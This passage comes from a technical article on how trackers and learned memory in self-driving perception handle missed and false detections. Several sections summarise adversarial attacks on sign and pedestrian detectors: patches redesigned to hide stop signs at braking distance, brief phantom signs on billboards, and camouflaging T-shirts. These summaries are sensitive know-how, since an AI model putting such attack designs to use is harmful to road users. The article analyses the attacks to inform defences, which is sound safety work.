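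The results don't prove that the errors were correlated from one chance to the next. With five independent chances, an attack would need a 90% chance of success at each to hide the sign from the Yaris in 60% of runs, and 94% to defeat the e-Note in 75%. Both figures are plausible, since a speed-limit sign with the patches fooled the research detectors in at least 96% of frames at every distance and speed. But single frames cannot have been independent. The cars approached from 50 m at 5 km/h, which takes 36 seconds, or 360 frames at 10 frames a second. If the frames were independent, an attack would have to work in 99.86% of them to hide the sign in all 360 in 60% of runs. Setting m to the number of frames would therefore greatly overestimate how well memory protects against hiding.

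The photographs from these tests also show two ways a hidden sign can leave the car with the wrong speed limit. The e-Note read the 30 km/h sign as 60. The Yaris missed the sign and kept displaying an earlier limit of 50 km/h. Memory made this miss worse, because the display would otherwise have been blank. A planner following the old limit would drive 20 km/h too fast.

Bad weather can also be a lasting cause of missed signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that recognised only 54% of 39 unaltered speed-limit signs in about 35 minutes of driving through roadworks. Its predictions were unstable in heavy fog and rain at night. Even so, it read at least one sign in nine of the ten recordings. Road authorities repeat speed-limit signs, so each further sign gives the system another chance to replace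 an outdated limit. If misses were independent, the system would have a 5% chance of missing every sign in a recording with four signs. One such failure in ten recordings is too little data to tell whether the real rate is higher.

### False signs that stay in memory

Earlier tests on driver-assistance systems showed that a false sign may need to appear only briefly to affect a car. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into an advertisement for half a second and played it on a television screen beside a test road. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes more than a second even from 20 km/h, so the car probably kept reacting after the sign disappeared.

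In related tests, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision*, an exposure of 0.42 seconds was enough for the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance unit. At 10 frames a second, the shorter exposure covers at most two frames and the longer one at least four, so a tracker that requires four hits would reject only the shorter one.

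Ma and colleagues designed patterns that the detector recognises as traffic signs but most people see as a logo or street art. One pattern imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and another a "Children Crossing" sign. In tests on two production cars, with ten passes per scenario, the patterns produced a false sign on the display in 97% of runs. These results provide little evidence about memory, because a research detector recognised the speed-limit pattern as a sign in 97.7% of frames on sunny days, so a system that displayed only the signs detected in the latest frame would have shown it too.

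Memory would matter more for Ma and colleagues' false stop sign at night, which fooled the detector in only 47.8% of frames. They state that memory could raise the success rate to 100% for the whole system, but they didn't test a stop sign on the production cars. The formula gives a 96% chance that the sign fools the detector at least once in five independent attempts, and a 73% chance in two.

After every run, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear. Otherwise, one successful reading could have counted as a success in the following runs too, so the same precaution is useful for anyone repeating such tests.

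### Requiring more than one reading

An engineer can keep the long memory but require two or three readings during the approach before the system memorises a sign. The table assumes five independent chances to read a sign. The first two columns of results are for attacks that work half the time. The last two are for an ordinary detector that reads a real sign at 90% of its chances and reports a false one at 2%.

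| Readings required | Attack hides a sign | Attack plants a sign | Ordinary sign missed | Ordinary false sign memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 19% | 81% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.9% | 0.008% |

For ordinary errors, requiring two readings is clearly better than one, because it makes false signs 25 times rarer while the system still misses only about one real sign in 2,000. It helps much less against attacks, because making false signs harder to plant also makes real signs easier to hide. The two readings must also come from noticeably different distances to count as separate evidence.

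The system should memorise a sign only if successive readings put it at one place on the ground, which removes some false signs entirely. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a pattern on the back of a vehicle or on clothing, and Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* lists stickers on the vehicle ahead as a possible cause of errors. A car travelling at 20 m/s gets 10 m closer to a fixed sign in half a second, so a sign first seen at 40 m should look a third larger, while a sticker on a vehicle moving at the same speed stays the same size. This check doesn't help against a billboard, which is also fixed.

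### When to forget a sign

A car can discard a stop sign once it has passed it, but a speed limit still applies beyond the sign, so the system needs different rules for when to discard it. Mazda's system stops displaying a limit when the car changes direction or the camera recognises a different one. Toyota's system may drop a sign after a turn, or when it has detected no new sign for a certain distance. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* displays a sign until the car reaches a predetermined time and distance. Dropping old signs is sensible for a display that a driver can check against the road. A self-driving car that discards a limit still has to choose a speed, so it needs a cautious default for that kind of road.

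Another Mazda rule would not carry over to self-driving cars. If the navigation system has no speed limit for the road, the display stops showing a limit once the driver has exceeded it by 30 km/h or more after a certain time. The rule in effect treats the driver's speed as evidence that the reading was wrong. A self-driving car that obeys a false limit would never produce this evidence.

Failing to detect a remembered sign despite a clear view of its location is also evidence that the sign is not there. As with other tracked objects, a miss is stronger evidence when the detector was likely to see the sign. Suppose the tracker gives a sign a 95% probability of being real, and the detector has a 1% chance of reporting a sign there if none exists. If the detector finds real signs in 31% of frames at that distance, a miss lowers the probability only to 93%. At close range, where it finds them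 in 98% of frames, one miss lowers the probability to 28% and a second to below 1%, if the misses are independent.

This rule weakens the protection that memory provides. If the last clear view decides whether the sign stays in memory, an attacker only has to hide the sign at close range, and the chance of success rises from xᵐ back to x. Evidence from another type of sensor would make deletion safer. Lidar can distinguish a stop sign with a patch on it, which is still a plate on a pole, from a stop sign in an advertisement, which is part of a flat screen. This helps only if the software uses the second sensor's measurements. Nassi and colleagues found that the Tesla treated the image as a real sign although it had no depth.

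A map can protect against hiding by supplying a sign that the camera missed. Tsuruoka and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because detailed maps are expensive, cover limited areas, go out of date and omit temporary signs. They cite a survey in which 12 of 13 major manufacturers relied only on cameras for sign recognition. However, Mazda's and Toyota's manuals describe systems that can also take speed limits from the navigation system.

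The system should not discard a clear sign reading because it conflicts with the map, mainly because the sign may be temporary. At roadworks, the map may give a limit of 55 mph where a new sign shows 25. The system could require another reading before it memorises the sign, and drive at the lower limit in the meantime. On a motorway, it should first check that the lower limit is plausible, since a false 5 km/h limit could make the car brake hard in fast traffic.

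Independent figures on how often these rules go wrong should soon be easier to get. The European Transport Safety Council's article *Euro NCAP* reports that, from 2026, the car-safety programme Euro NCAP checks the accuracy of speed-limit information on public roads. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that the route must cover at least three countries and that Euro NCAP now measures accuracy itself instead of relying on manufacturers' figures. Engineers could learn more from these drives by recording missed signs separately from limits that stayed on the display too long, because a longer memory reduces the first error but increases the second.

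## Memory inside learned driving networks

Many newer driving networks carry information between frames as learned features, which are arrays of numbers that get their meaning from training. Unlike a place-based memory for signs, these networks have no entries that an engineer can read and no rules for deleting them. Such a network can still remember an object through a missed detection, but it may have no hit count or reserved age, so an engineer has to find out by experiment how long it remembers the object.

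### What passes from frame to frame

The simplest memory is a window of recent images. AutoVLA, which turns camera images and a navigation command into a path, takes the newest frame and three earlier ones, spaced half a second apart (Guo and Song, 2026, *Hidden Hazards*). Each image drops out of the input after two seconds.

Other networks store features so that they don't have to process old images again. BEVFormer, from 2022, converts the camera images into a top-down grid of features. It shifts and rotates the previous grid to account for the car's movement, then combines it with the new one. This adjustment doesn't account for the movement of other cars, so the network has to learn where their features have gone.

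An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and estimates whether each one is occupied, often with a class and a direction of movement. It can therefore show an object whose class is unknown. *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (2025) compares two ways of remembering such a grid. One keeps a queue of features from the last few frames, which takes more storage for each frame kept. The other keeps a single memory fixed to the scene. The network reads the features for the area around the car from this memory and writes the updated features back. Like place-based memory, this second method suits walls and parked cars better than pedestrians, who move out of their cells.

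End-to-end networks, which are trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a path, can also reuse their earlier plans, as the network in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) does along with its earlier predictions. Other networks keep a separate vector, called an object query, for each possible object. An object query is the closest learned equivalent of a track.

### One object query from first sight to deletion

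StreamPETR, a camera-based detector presented in *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2023), processes each frame as follows:

1. An image encoder turns the new camera images into features.
2. The network combines a fixed set of fresh queries with queries from the previous frame. Each has a position in space and a vector that describes what may be there.
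3. It converts the old positions into the car's present coordinates. Each stored query also comes with a velocity and the time since it was stored, so the network can allow for the object's movement.
4. A transformer, a type of network that learns which inputs are relevant to each other, compares the queries with the memory and the new image features. Each query then produces a box, a class, a velocity and a score.
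5. The network stores the highest-scoring queries and discards those of the oldest frame in the queue.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The network registers the pedestrian when a query for them first scores high enough to enter the memory, which can happen in the first frame, as if H were 1. In the next frame, the stored query starts close to the pedestrian, making them easier to detect again. A false detection that enters the memory also becomes more likely to recur. Engineers can require a higher score for the planner's list than for the memory.

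If a bus then hides the pedestrian, the stored query still enters the next frame, but the image shows a bus at that position. The network may report the pedestrian with a lower score or not at all, depending partly on the training labels. It learns to coast, or keep reporting hidden pedestrians, if the labels include them, and to drop them otherwise. A labelling rule can therefore affect how long the network coasts, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

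The network has no counter for deletion either. It drops the pedestrian's query once enough other queries outscore it, and older copies leave the queue as new entries arrive. But the network uses older queries to compute newer ones, so information about the pedestrian can remain after every stored copy is gone, and the queue's length doesn't limit how long that information lasts.

MOTR, a tracking network from 2021, is closer to an explicit tracker. It keeps one query per object from frame to frame and removes the query after its score has stayed low for a set number of frames.

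### How learned memory compares with an explicit tracker

A learned memory can help when an object is partly hidden by combining weak evidence from several frames. *DREAM* (2026) compares a lidar point classifier with and without memory. Memory helped most at long range, where there are few points, and in one example the labels stayed stable while objects became partly hidden. These results are only limited evidence that memory would help with a pedestrian who is completely out of sight. An explicit tracker keeps a hidden object for a known time, then drops it abruptly. *ADPerf* (2025) describes a system that dropped frames under heavy load, so its tracker deleted obstacles that had gone undetected for more than a second. They came back without any history, their predicted paths were poor, and the car froze while it kept replanning.

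Learned memory can adapt to the detector's reliability more easily than an explicit tracker, which needs someone to measure the detection rate at each distance and in each kind of weather. A network trained together with its detector is exposed to that detector's errors throughout training, and can learn that detections of distant pedestrians often flicker. It may not have learned to handle conditions missing from the training data.

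Explicit object lists are much easier to inspect after a failure than stored feature vectors, which can't be read directly. Investigators of the Tempe crash could reconstruct the woman's class and predicted path at each moment because the software had explicit values for both. Some end-to-end networks produce readable intermediate detections, tracks and maps, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives UniAD and SparseDrive as examples. But if the planner also receives learned features, the readable list may not explain the plan. An engineer can test this by removing one object's query, running the same frames again and checking whether the planned path changes.

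The explicit tracker's clearest advantage is a known expiry time, set by R. Many learned memories have no such setting and blend old and new features instead. Dey, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *RCT-AD*, use this update for each tracked object:

new memory = γ × old memory + (1 − γ) × new features

At each frame, the network multiplies the weight of the old memory contents by γ, which it sets according to how reliable the new features seem. If γ is 0.9, the old contents lose half their weight in about 7 frames but never disappear completely. If poor visibility raises γ to 0.99, halving takes 69 frames, or almost 7 seconds at 10 frames a second, so wrong information lasts longer when the sensors are less able to correct it.

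Designers can put a firm limit on a learned memory. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores a fixed number of past planning states and reuses one only if the frames are continuous and the navigation command is unchanged. It saves each state as it was before the memory influenced it, so an error cannot pass from one entry to the next. These limits apply only to the planning memory, so the perception network may still carry older errors. Remembered plans can also mislead the planner while the command stays the same. *Not All History Helps* (2026) describes this problem during braking, stopping and restarting, when the speed trend in an earlier plan no longer applies.

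The time limit for keeping an unmatched object also has to be short. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, keeps such objects for a few frames to cover brief gaps in detection. In pilot tests, keeping them for 5 or 8 frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output.

### Tests with hidden, frozen and missing images

Guo and Song tested how well AutoVLA's four-frame window compensates for a gap in perception. They added artificial glare to 688 scenes from nuScenes, each with a road user in the car's path, so that the glare covered that road user. They then checked whether the path planned for the next five seconds would hit any road user in the way, given where each one actually went.

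With clean images, 16.1% of plans led to a collision. Strong glare over the road user in all four frames raised the collision rate to 20.9%. When the glare was in only the newest frame, the rate was 16.6%, a difference within the noise. Somewhat weaker glare over a different part of the image had no clear effect, so the harm came from hiding the road user.

The earlier frames did not fully restore the plan. With glare in only the newest frame, the planned paths were on average 0.87 m longer than with clean images, about the same as with glare in all four frames (0.85 m). Given the uncertainty in the collision result, the collision rate could also have risen by up to 2.5 percentage points. The test is good evidence that earlier frames prevent many of the added collisions, but it does not show that a single bad frame is harmless.

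When a dark patch hid the road user in all four frames, AutoVLA mostly failed by driving on. In the scenes where the patch caused a new collision, 92% of the plans went further than the plan made without the patch, by 5.4 m on average. Qwen-Drive, another driving network, planned to go more slowly when the road user was hidden. It still slowed down in real night recordings, but its collision rate was 9 percentage points higher when the patch covered the road user than when it covered the far side of the image.

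Guo and Song also added an explicit memory in front of the network. The memory keeps the last clean image and uses it to fill in degraded areas of the current one, or to replace the current image entirely if more than a quarter of it is degraded. With the road user hidden, this reduced AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0%. The replacement image was two seconds old, but the cars in these scenes had a median speed of only 1.9 m/s, and more than a third were stationary. At that median speed, a car moves less than 4 m in two seconds. At 20 m/s it moves 40 m, so the method may work much less well on a fast road.

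In these tests the plan never moved the car, but Huang, Wan and colleagues used a simulator in which it did (*Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, 2026). When they froze the camera images at random for up to 1 or 3 seconds but kept giving the networks the car's current speed and position, collision rates stayed close to normal. In a separate test, they repeated the last driving command whenever a new plan took longer than half a second, and a network called SimLingo collided on 80% to 90% of routes.

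*SWIFT* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to late commands. The system's driving score in simulation fell from 75.62 with a delay of 0.1 seconds to 50.24 with 0.5 seconds and 11.32 with 1 second. The longer delays also made the system decide less often, which probably contributed to the drop.

Old images seem to do less harm than old commands, since the car can still correct its steering and speed while it follows a slightly outdated path. But a frozen image, unlike a black one, still shows the objects that were there before. Random freezes also often don't coincide with the moment a pedestrian steps out, so an average over whole routes can hide the most dangerous cases.

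Tests on recorded drives can also make a network seem robust to missing frames even if it makes little use of the images. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the perception input hardly changed the usual scores, because the car's own motion largely determined them. The network in *Bridging Past and Future* did use its images. Blank images increased its average path error from 0.59 to 2.76 m and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%, so its remembered predictions and plans could not replace the cameras.

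### Can bad frames contaminate later ones?

Corrupted history can make a network with memory perform worse than one without it. In *ReSMap*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a network that maps lane lines, crossings and road edges from camera images and stored satellite pictures. They built one version that remembers camera features and one that processes each frame separately, then replaced some or all of the camera images with black ones. The table shows mapping accuracy (mAP), where 100 is perfect.

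| Black cameras | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 47.3 |
| Front | 50.3 | 44.2 |
| Three front cameras | 45.1 | 42.6 |
| All six | 32.9 | 40.1 |

Memory helped as long as some cameras worked, but it helped less as more cameras failed, and it made the result worse when all six were black. The same reversal occurred on a second driving dataset, Argoverse 2, where the score with all cameras black was 30.9 with memory and 46.9 without.

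To find the cause, Kim and colleagues measured the network's confidence in its camera features. With all cameras black, this confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.17 in the version with memory and from 0.69 to 0.28 in the version without. Confidence in the satellite features did not change. They concluded that corrupted camera features entered the memory and combined with those of later frames. As they also mention, part of the loss may occur simply because the version with memory relies more on the cameras in normal conditions and so is affected more when they fail.

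The cameras stayed black throughout each test, so the results don't show how long the damage lasts after the images return. An engineer could measure this by blacking out one second of a recording, restoring the images, and counting the frames until the output matches an undamaged run. The damage should last at most two seconds with a window like AutoVLA's, but it has no guaranteed limit with a memory that feeds back into itself.

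More training on damaged features hardly helped an earlier version of the network with memory, which scored 36.0 with all cameras black, compared with 35.5 without that training. How a network combines frames seems to matter more. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that combining short and long histories improved one detector's resilience to lost frames by almost 10%, but that some other networks with memory were no more robust than those without. *ModalPatch* (2026) uses earlier frames to predict the missing features and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. In its examples, this let detectors find objects when camera and lidar data were both missing.

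A network can also check a frame before storing it. Dey and colleagues score each frame's reliability from five measures, including detection confidence and image blur. If the score is low, the network tries to repair the frame with reliable older features before storing it, and if that fails, it uses the most reliable stored frame instead. This should keep out a black image, but two of the five measures give a frame a higher score when it agrees with earlier frames. If the memory is already wrong, a correct new frame may therefore look unreliable, much as a Kalman filter's gate can reject correct detections once a track has drifted.

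### What Waymo has published about explicit objects

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, says one part of its network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs both explicit objects and learned features (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The objects help the system check its decisions while driving. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also shows objects and sensor features passing together to the part that predicts traffic and chooses driving actions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Waymo describes each object with a learned vector, but this is the journalist's inference from a 2024 research paper.

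Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company is moving to fewer, larger models but won't combine everything into one. A separate safety system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software says that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its competitors take that approach.

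Waymo's two posts don't say how long an object stays on the list after its last detection, or whether the planner can react to an object that appears only in the learned features. They also don't make clear how independent the safety check is. The 2026 post calls it independent, but according to the 2025 post, the part of the network that generates the paths also produces signals for checking them. If the check relies on those signals to locate objects, a pedestrian missing from the network's memory could be missing from both the plan and the check.

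## What happens when detection errors last

With a reserved age of R = 6, a tracker hides up to five misses in a row and deletes the track on the sixth. A detector's average miss rate is a poor predictor of how often six misses occur in a row, because the same average can come from isolated misses or from long runs.

### Two detectors that each miss one frame in ten

A two-state Markov chain is the simplest model of misses that come in runs. In each frame the detector is in one of two states, hit or miss, and the chance of each state in the next frame depends only on the present one. The model needs two numbers:

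- a, the chance that a miss follows a hit
- b, the chance that a hit follows a miss

Each miss run ends with probability b in every frame, so runs last 1/b frames on average. Let m be the share of all frames that are misses. Over a long drive, miss runs start as often as they end, so

(1 − m) a = m b

Each side of this equation is the number of miss runs per frame. A run reaches length R only if its first miss is followed by R − 1 more, which has probability (1 − b)^(R − 1). The tracker therefore deletes the track at a rate of

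deletions per frame = m b (1 − b)^(R − 1)

Two detectors that both miss 10% of frames can lose tracks at very different rates. If the first detector's misses are independent, a hit follows a miss 90% of the time, so b is 0.9. Its deletion rate is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1⁵ per frame, or 0.0009 deletions per 1,000 frames. At 10 frames a second, that is one every 31 hours, which matches the earlier formula for independent misses. If the second detector's misses come in runs that average 10 frames, b is 0.1. Its deletion rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ per frame, or 5.9 deletions per 1,000 frames. That is one every 17 seconds, more than 6,000 times as often as with the first detector.

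The next table keeps the miss rate at 10% and R at 6. The last column includes the time to register the object again with H = 4.

| Average miss run | Deletions per 1,000 frames | Share of frames in which the object is off the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent) | 0.0009 | 0.0005% |
| 2 frames | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| 5 frames | 6.6 | 5.4% |
| 10 frames | 5.9 | 7.8% |
| 20 frames | 3.9 | 8.9% |
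| 50 frames | 1.8 | 9.6% |

Deletions are most frequent when the average run is as long as R. When runs are longer on average, deletions are rarer, but each one removes the object for longer. Without a tracker, the object would be missing from the planner's input in 10% of frames. For the detector with 10-frame runs, the tracker reduces that only to 7.8%.

A larger R is not a practical remedy. The second detector would need an R of about 90, or nine seconds of coasting, to lose tracks as rarely as the first, but the predicted position of a braking car can be off by 12 m after two seconds.

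Real detectors have both single misses and long runs, and the long runs cause nearly all the deletions. Even if only a tenth of the missed frames came in runs averaging 10 frames and the rest were independent, the tracker would still lose the track about every three minutes. An engineer can check for runs in any labelled recording by measuring how often a miss is followed by another. For the two detectors above, this happens after 10% and 90% of misses, respectively.

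### Causes that last longer than the tracker's memory

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) lists several conditions that make detection worse, including distance, shadows, a low sun and dark surfaces that reflect little lidar light. Most of these conditions last longer than half a second.

| Cause of misses | What usually ends it |
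|---|---|
| Distance | the car gets closer |
| Partial occlusion | the object or the obstacle moves |
| Glare | the car turns or enters shade |
| Heavy rain or smoke | the weather clears or the car drives out of it |
| Dirty lens | cleaning |
| Unusual appearance | a software update |
| Printed pattern | its removal, or a distance at which it stops working |

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s behind a parked van 5 m long is at least partly hidden for about 36 frames. Glare can last for the length of a street and hide every object in the affected part of the image at once.

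Dirt on a lens is especially dangerous when it hides an object on a collision course. If two road users on course to collide keep the same speed and direction, each stays at the same angle from the other until impact. A smudge at that angle can hide the other vehicle until the vehicle's image grows larger than the smudge. A smudge near the centre of the image can hide the car ahead in the same way, because that car stays near the centre.

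Crashes have already happened in glare, fog and airborne dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA counted nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal. It also found further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system is supposed to detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

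### Long gaps, short gaps and crossing pedestrians

Piazzoni and colleagues tested whether long gaps in detection matter more than frequent ones. They connected Apollo 3.5 to a driving simulator and replaced its perception software with a program that passed the simulator's true objects to the planner. In one scenario, the self-driving car followed another vehicle to a red light, and the program left that vehicle out of some frames according to a two-state Markov chain. The researchers varied both the share of frames with a detection and the average length of the gaps, and ran each experiment at least 30 times.

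The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. No tracker hid the missed detections from the planner, so each gap corresponds to the time after a tracker has deleted a track.

A short calculation explains the result. Suppose a self-driving car follows another at the same speed, and accelerates at 2 m/s² whenever that car disappears from its list of objects. If the car ahead is missing for t seconds, the self-driving car gets t² metres closer. Ten disappearances of half a second bring it 0.25 m closer each time, and it can recover that distance in between. One disappearance of five seconds brings it 25 m closer and leaves it travelling 10 m/s faster than the car ahead.

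Short gaps can still be harmful. In another scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road, and the software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the track, so the next detection started a new one. As the chance of losing the track approached 50%, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with the crash in Tempe. The planner needed the pedestrian's speed to predict the collision because the pedestrian was only crossing the car's path. In the first scenario, the other vehicle was always in the car's path, so its position alone was enough reason to slow down.

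Of the two measures in the earlier table, the time an object spends off the list therefore matters more for a vehicle ahead, and the number of deletions matters more for anything about to cross, because each deletion erases the object's history.

Some failures in the same experiments came from the planner rather than from perception. The car could not reliably handle a pedestrian standing in the road even when its data were perfect, and distance errors of up to 12% made little difference.

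### Stop signs that the detector mostly missed

Wang and colleagues' tests on stop signs show how misleading an average can be. The researchers printed signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from a car's line of travel, in nine distance bands between 45 and 4 m. They measured how often a detector found the sign in each band, for five combinations of attack and detector. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph and dropped detections at the measured miss rates.

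The attacks hid the stop sign 5% to 71% of the time on average, yet the car never passed the stop line in 150 runs. The tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its braking point. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 m.

The 71% figure also overstates what that attack achieved, because the average includes five bands where YOLO v2 could not find even an unaltered sign.

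| Distance | Unaltered sign missed | Patched sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 0% | 42% |
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 10% |
| 10 to 15 m | 29% | 24% |
| 15 to 20 m | 69% | 65% |
| 20 to 45 m | 100% | 100% |

By the same average, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time. The patch raised that rate by only five percentage points, mostly at distances where the car was already too close to the sign for a miss to matter.

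Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances at which a miss can change the outcome. Errors closer than the braking distance come too late, and errors beyond the detector's range are unnecessary. The researchers also changed the mix of sign sizes used to create each pattern, which earlier attacks had weighted equally. A sign's size in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed it grows slowly at first and quickly as the car gets close. The number of frames in which the sign appears at size s is therefore proportional to 1/s².

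The table shows how often the car ran the sign, at speeds where it always stopped for an unaltered one.

| Detector and speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average increase is about 70 percentage points. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign 62% of the time overall, less often than the original attack on YOLO v2, which caused no violations. But at 35 mph, where the car needs about 20 m to stop, it hid the sign in almost every frame between 20 and 35 m. At 25 mph the same pattern failed because the detector found the sign in 96% of frames between 10 and 15 m. The violation rate at that speed reached 10% only after a further adjustment.

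Giving the tracker a longer memory did not help. With a reserved age of 40 frames and hard braking, the car still failed to stop at the sign in every run at 35 mph, most likely because the tracker never registered the sign in time. Between 20 and 25 m, the detector found the sign in about 7% of frames, so the four hits in a row needed to register it would be extremely rare.

Tests with a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector show even more clearly that a small change in the average miss rate can accompany a large change in collisions. For YOLO v5, redesigning the shirt's pattern raised the average miss rate over the nine distance bands only from 53% to 56%, but collisions rose from 23% to 80% of runs, averaged over the three speeds. The new pattern worked less well than the old one beyond 35 m, but between 10 and 15 m it raised the success rate from 17% to 62%. Across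 all three detectors, collisions rose from 47% to 82% of runs.

Each entry in these comparisons comes from only ten runs. A result of zero in ten is consistent with a true rate as high as 26%, and ten in ten with one as low as 74%. Most of the differences between the original and redesigned attacks are too large to be due to chance, but the rates are rough estimates.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation dropped detections at random within each distance band, so it reproduced each band's average miss rate but not any runs of consecutive misses. If a detector misses half of all frames independently, the chance that it misses six given frames in a row is 1.6%. If it misses the same share of frames in runs averaging 10 frames, the chance is 30%. The original attacks might therefore cause violations on a real road, even though they caused none in the simulation. All the attacks also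 required full knowledge of the detector, which an attacker may not have.

### False detections that keep coming back

A lasting error can also add objects. Wu and colleagues altered the images from a simulated car's camera for 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. They fed the results to two detectors, YOLO v3 and YOLO v4, each paired with four trackers. They measured the damage with HOTA, which is

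HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

With YOLO v3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, depending on the tracker. With YOLO v4, it fell to 25–27%. In the worst case, MOTA, which subtracts all errors from 100%, fell to −773%, or almost nine errors for every true object.

The attack made the detectors more confident in all their candidate boxes while shrinking the boxes, so the output filled with small false detections. A hit count can't filter these out if they recur in the same places. The trackers were largely unaffected at the start, but this is weak evidence of filtering, because the attack adjusted its changes by one step per frame and had produced few false detections by then.

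These results probably exaggerate the danger to a real car. Both detectors are several years old, and the attacker had to change the camera's images directly, which is much harder than putting a sticker on a sign. In a related attack that used one fixed pattern for every frame, most of the false objects were birds for YOLO v3 and chairs for YOLO v4. Wu and colleagues note that driving systems mainly track vehicles and often filter out such small boxes. They also measured only tracking scores, so the tests do not show how a planner would respond. The experiment still shows that standard trackers offer little protection once a detector's errors last long enough.

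### Objects that never get a track

R has no effect on an object that the tracker has not registered. Runs of misses also leave more objects unregistered. With H = 4 and 10 frames a second, the independent detector from the first example leaves about one object in 1,500 unregistered after two seconds in view, while the detector with 10-frame runs leaves one in 37. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 40 m in that time. If an object looks so unusual that the detector never finds it, the tracker will not register it at any setting of H or R.

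Recent recalls include failures that resemble this. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and follows 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. A chain is thin and hard for sensors to detect even at close range, so the error may persist as the car approaches. But Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, so the software may have been tracking some of them.

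Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The seven Bay Area cars ran the same software and made the same mistake on the same day, so their errors were not independent. A fleet of thousands of cars can repeat a lasting error many times before engineers correct it.

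A third filing, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), concerns heavy smoke. In June 2026, a driverless Zoox car entered an active fire scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events.

A construction zone or a cloud of smoke is also hard to represent as a list of objects. The tracker may have a correct entry for every cone but none for the closed lane. Waymo's update improves recognition, and it also slows the car when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone. This precaution helps when the software confirms the zone late or not at all.

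### The 2023 Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The engineering firm Exponent reviewed the collision, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of Exponent's report with California's utilities regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timeline from that report and the accompanying legal investigation.

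| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi starts to track the pedestrian |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at about 22 mph |
| −2.0 | Tracking of the pedestrian becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, while the robotaxi is 6.6 m short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
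| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | It stops, then moves off again within a tenth of a second |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 6 m |

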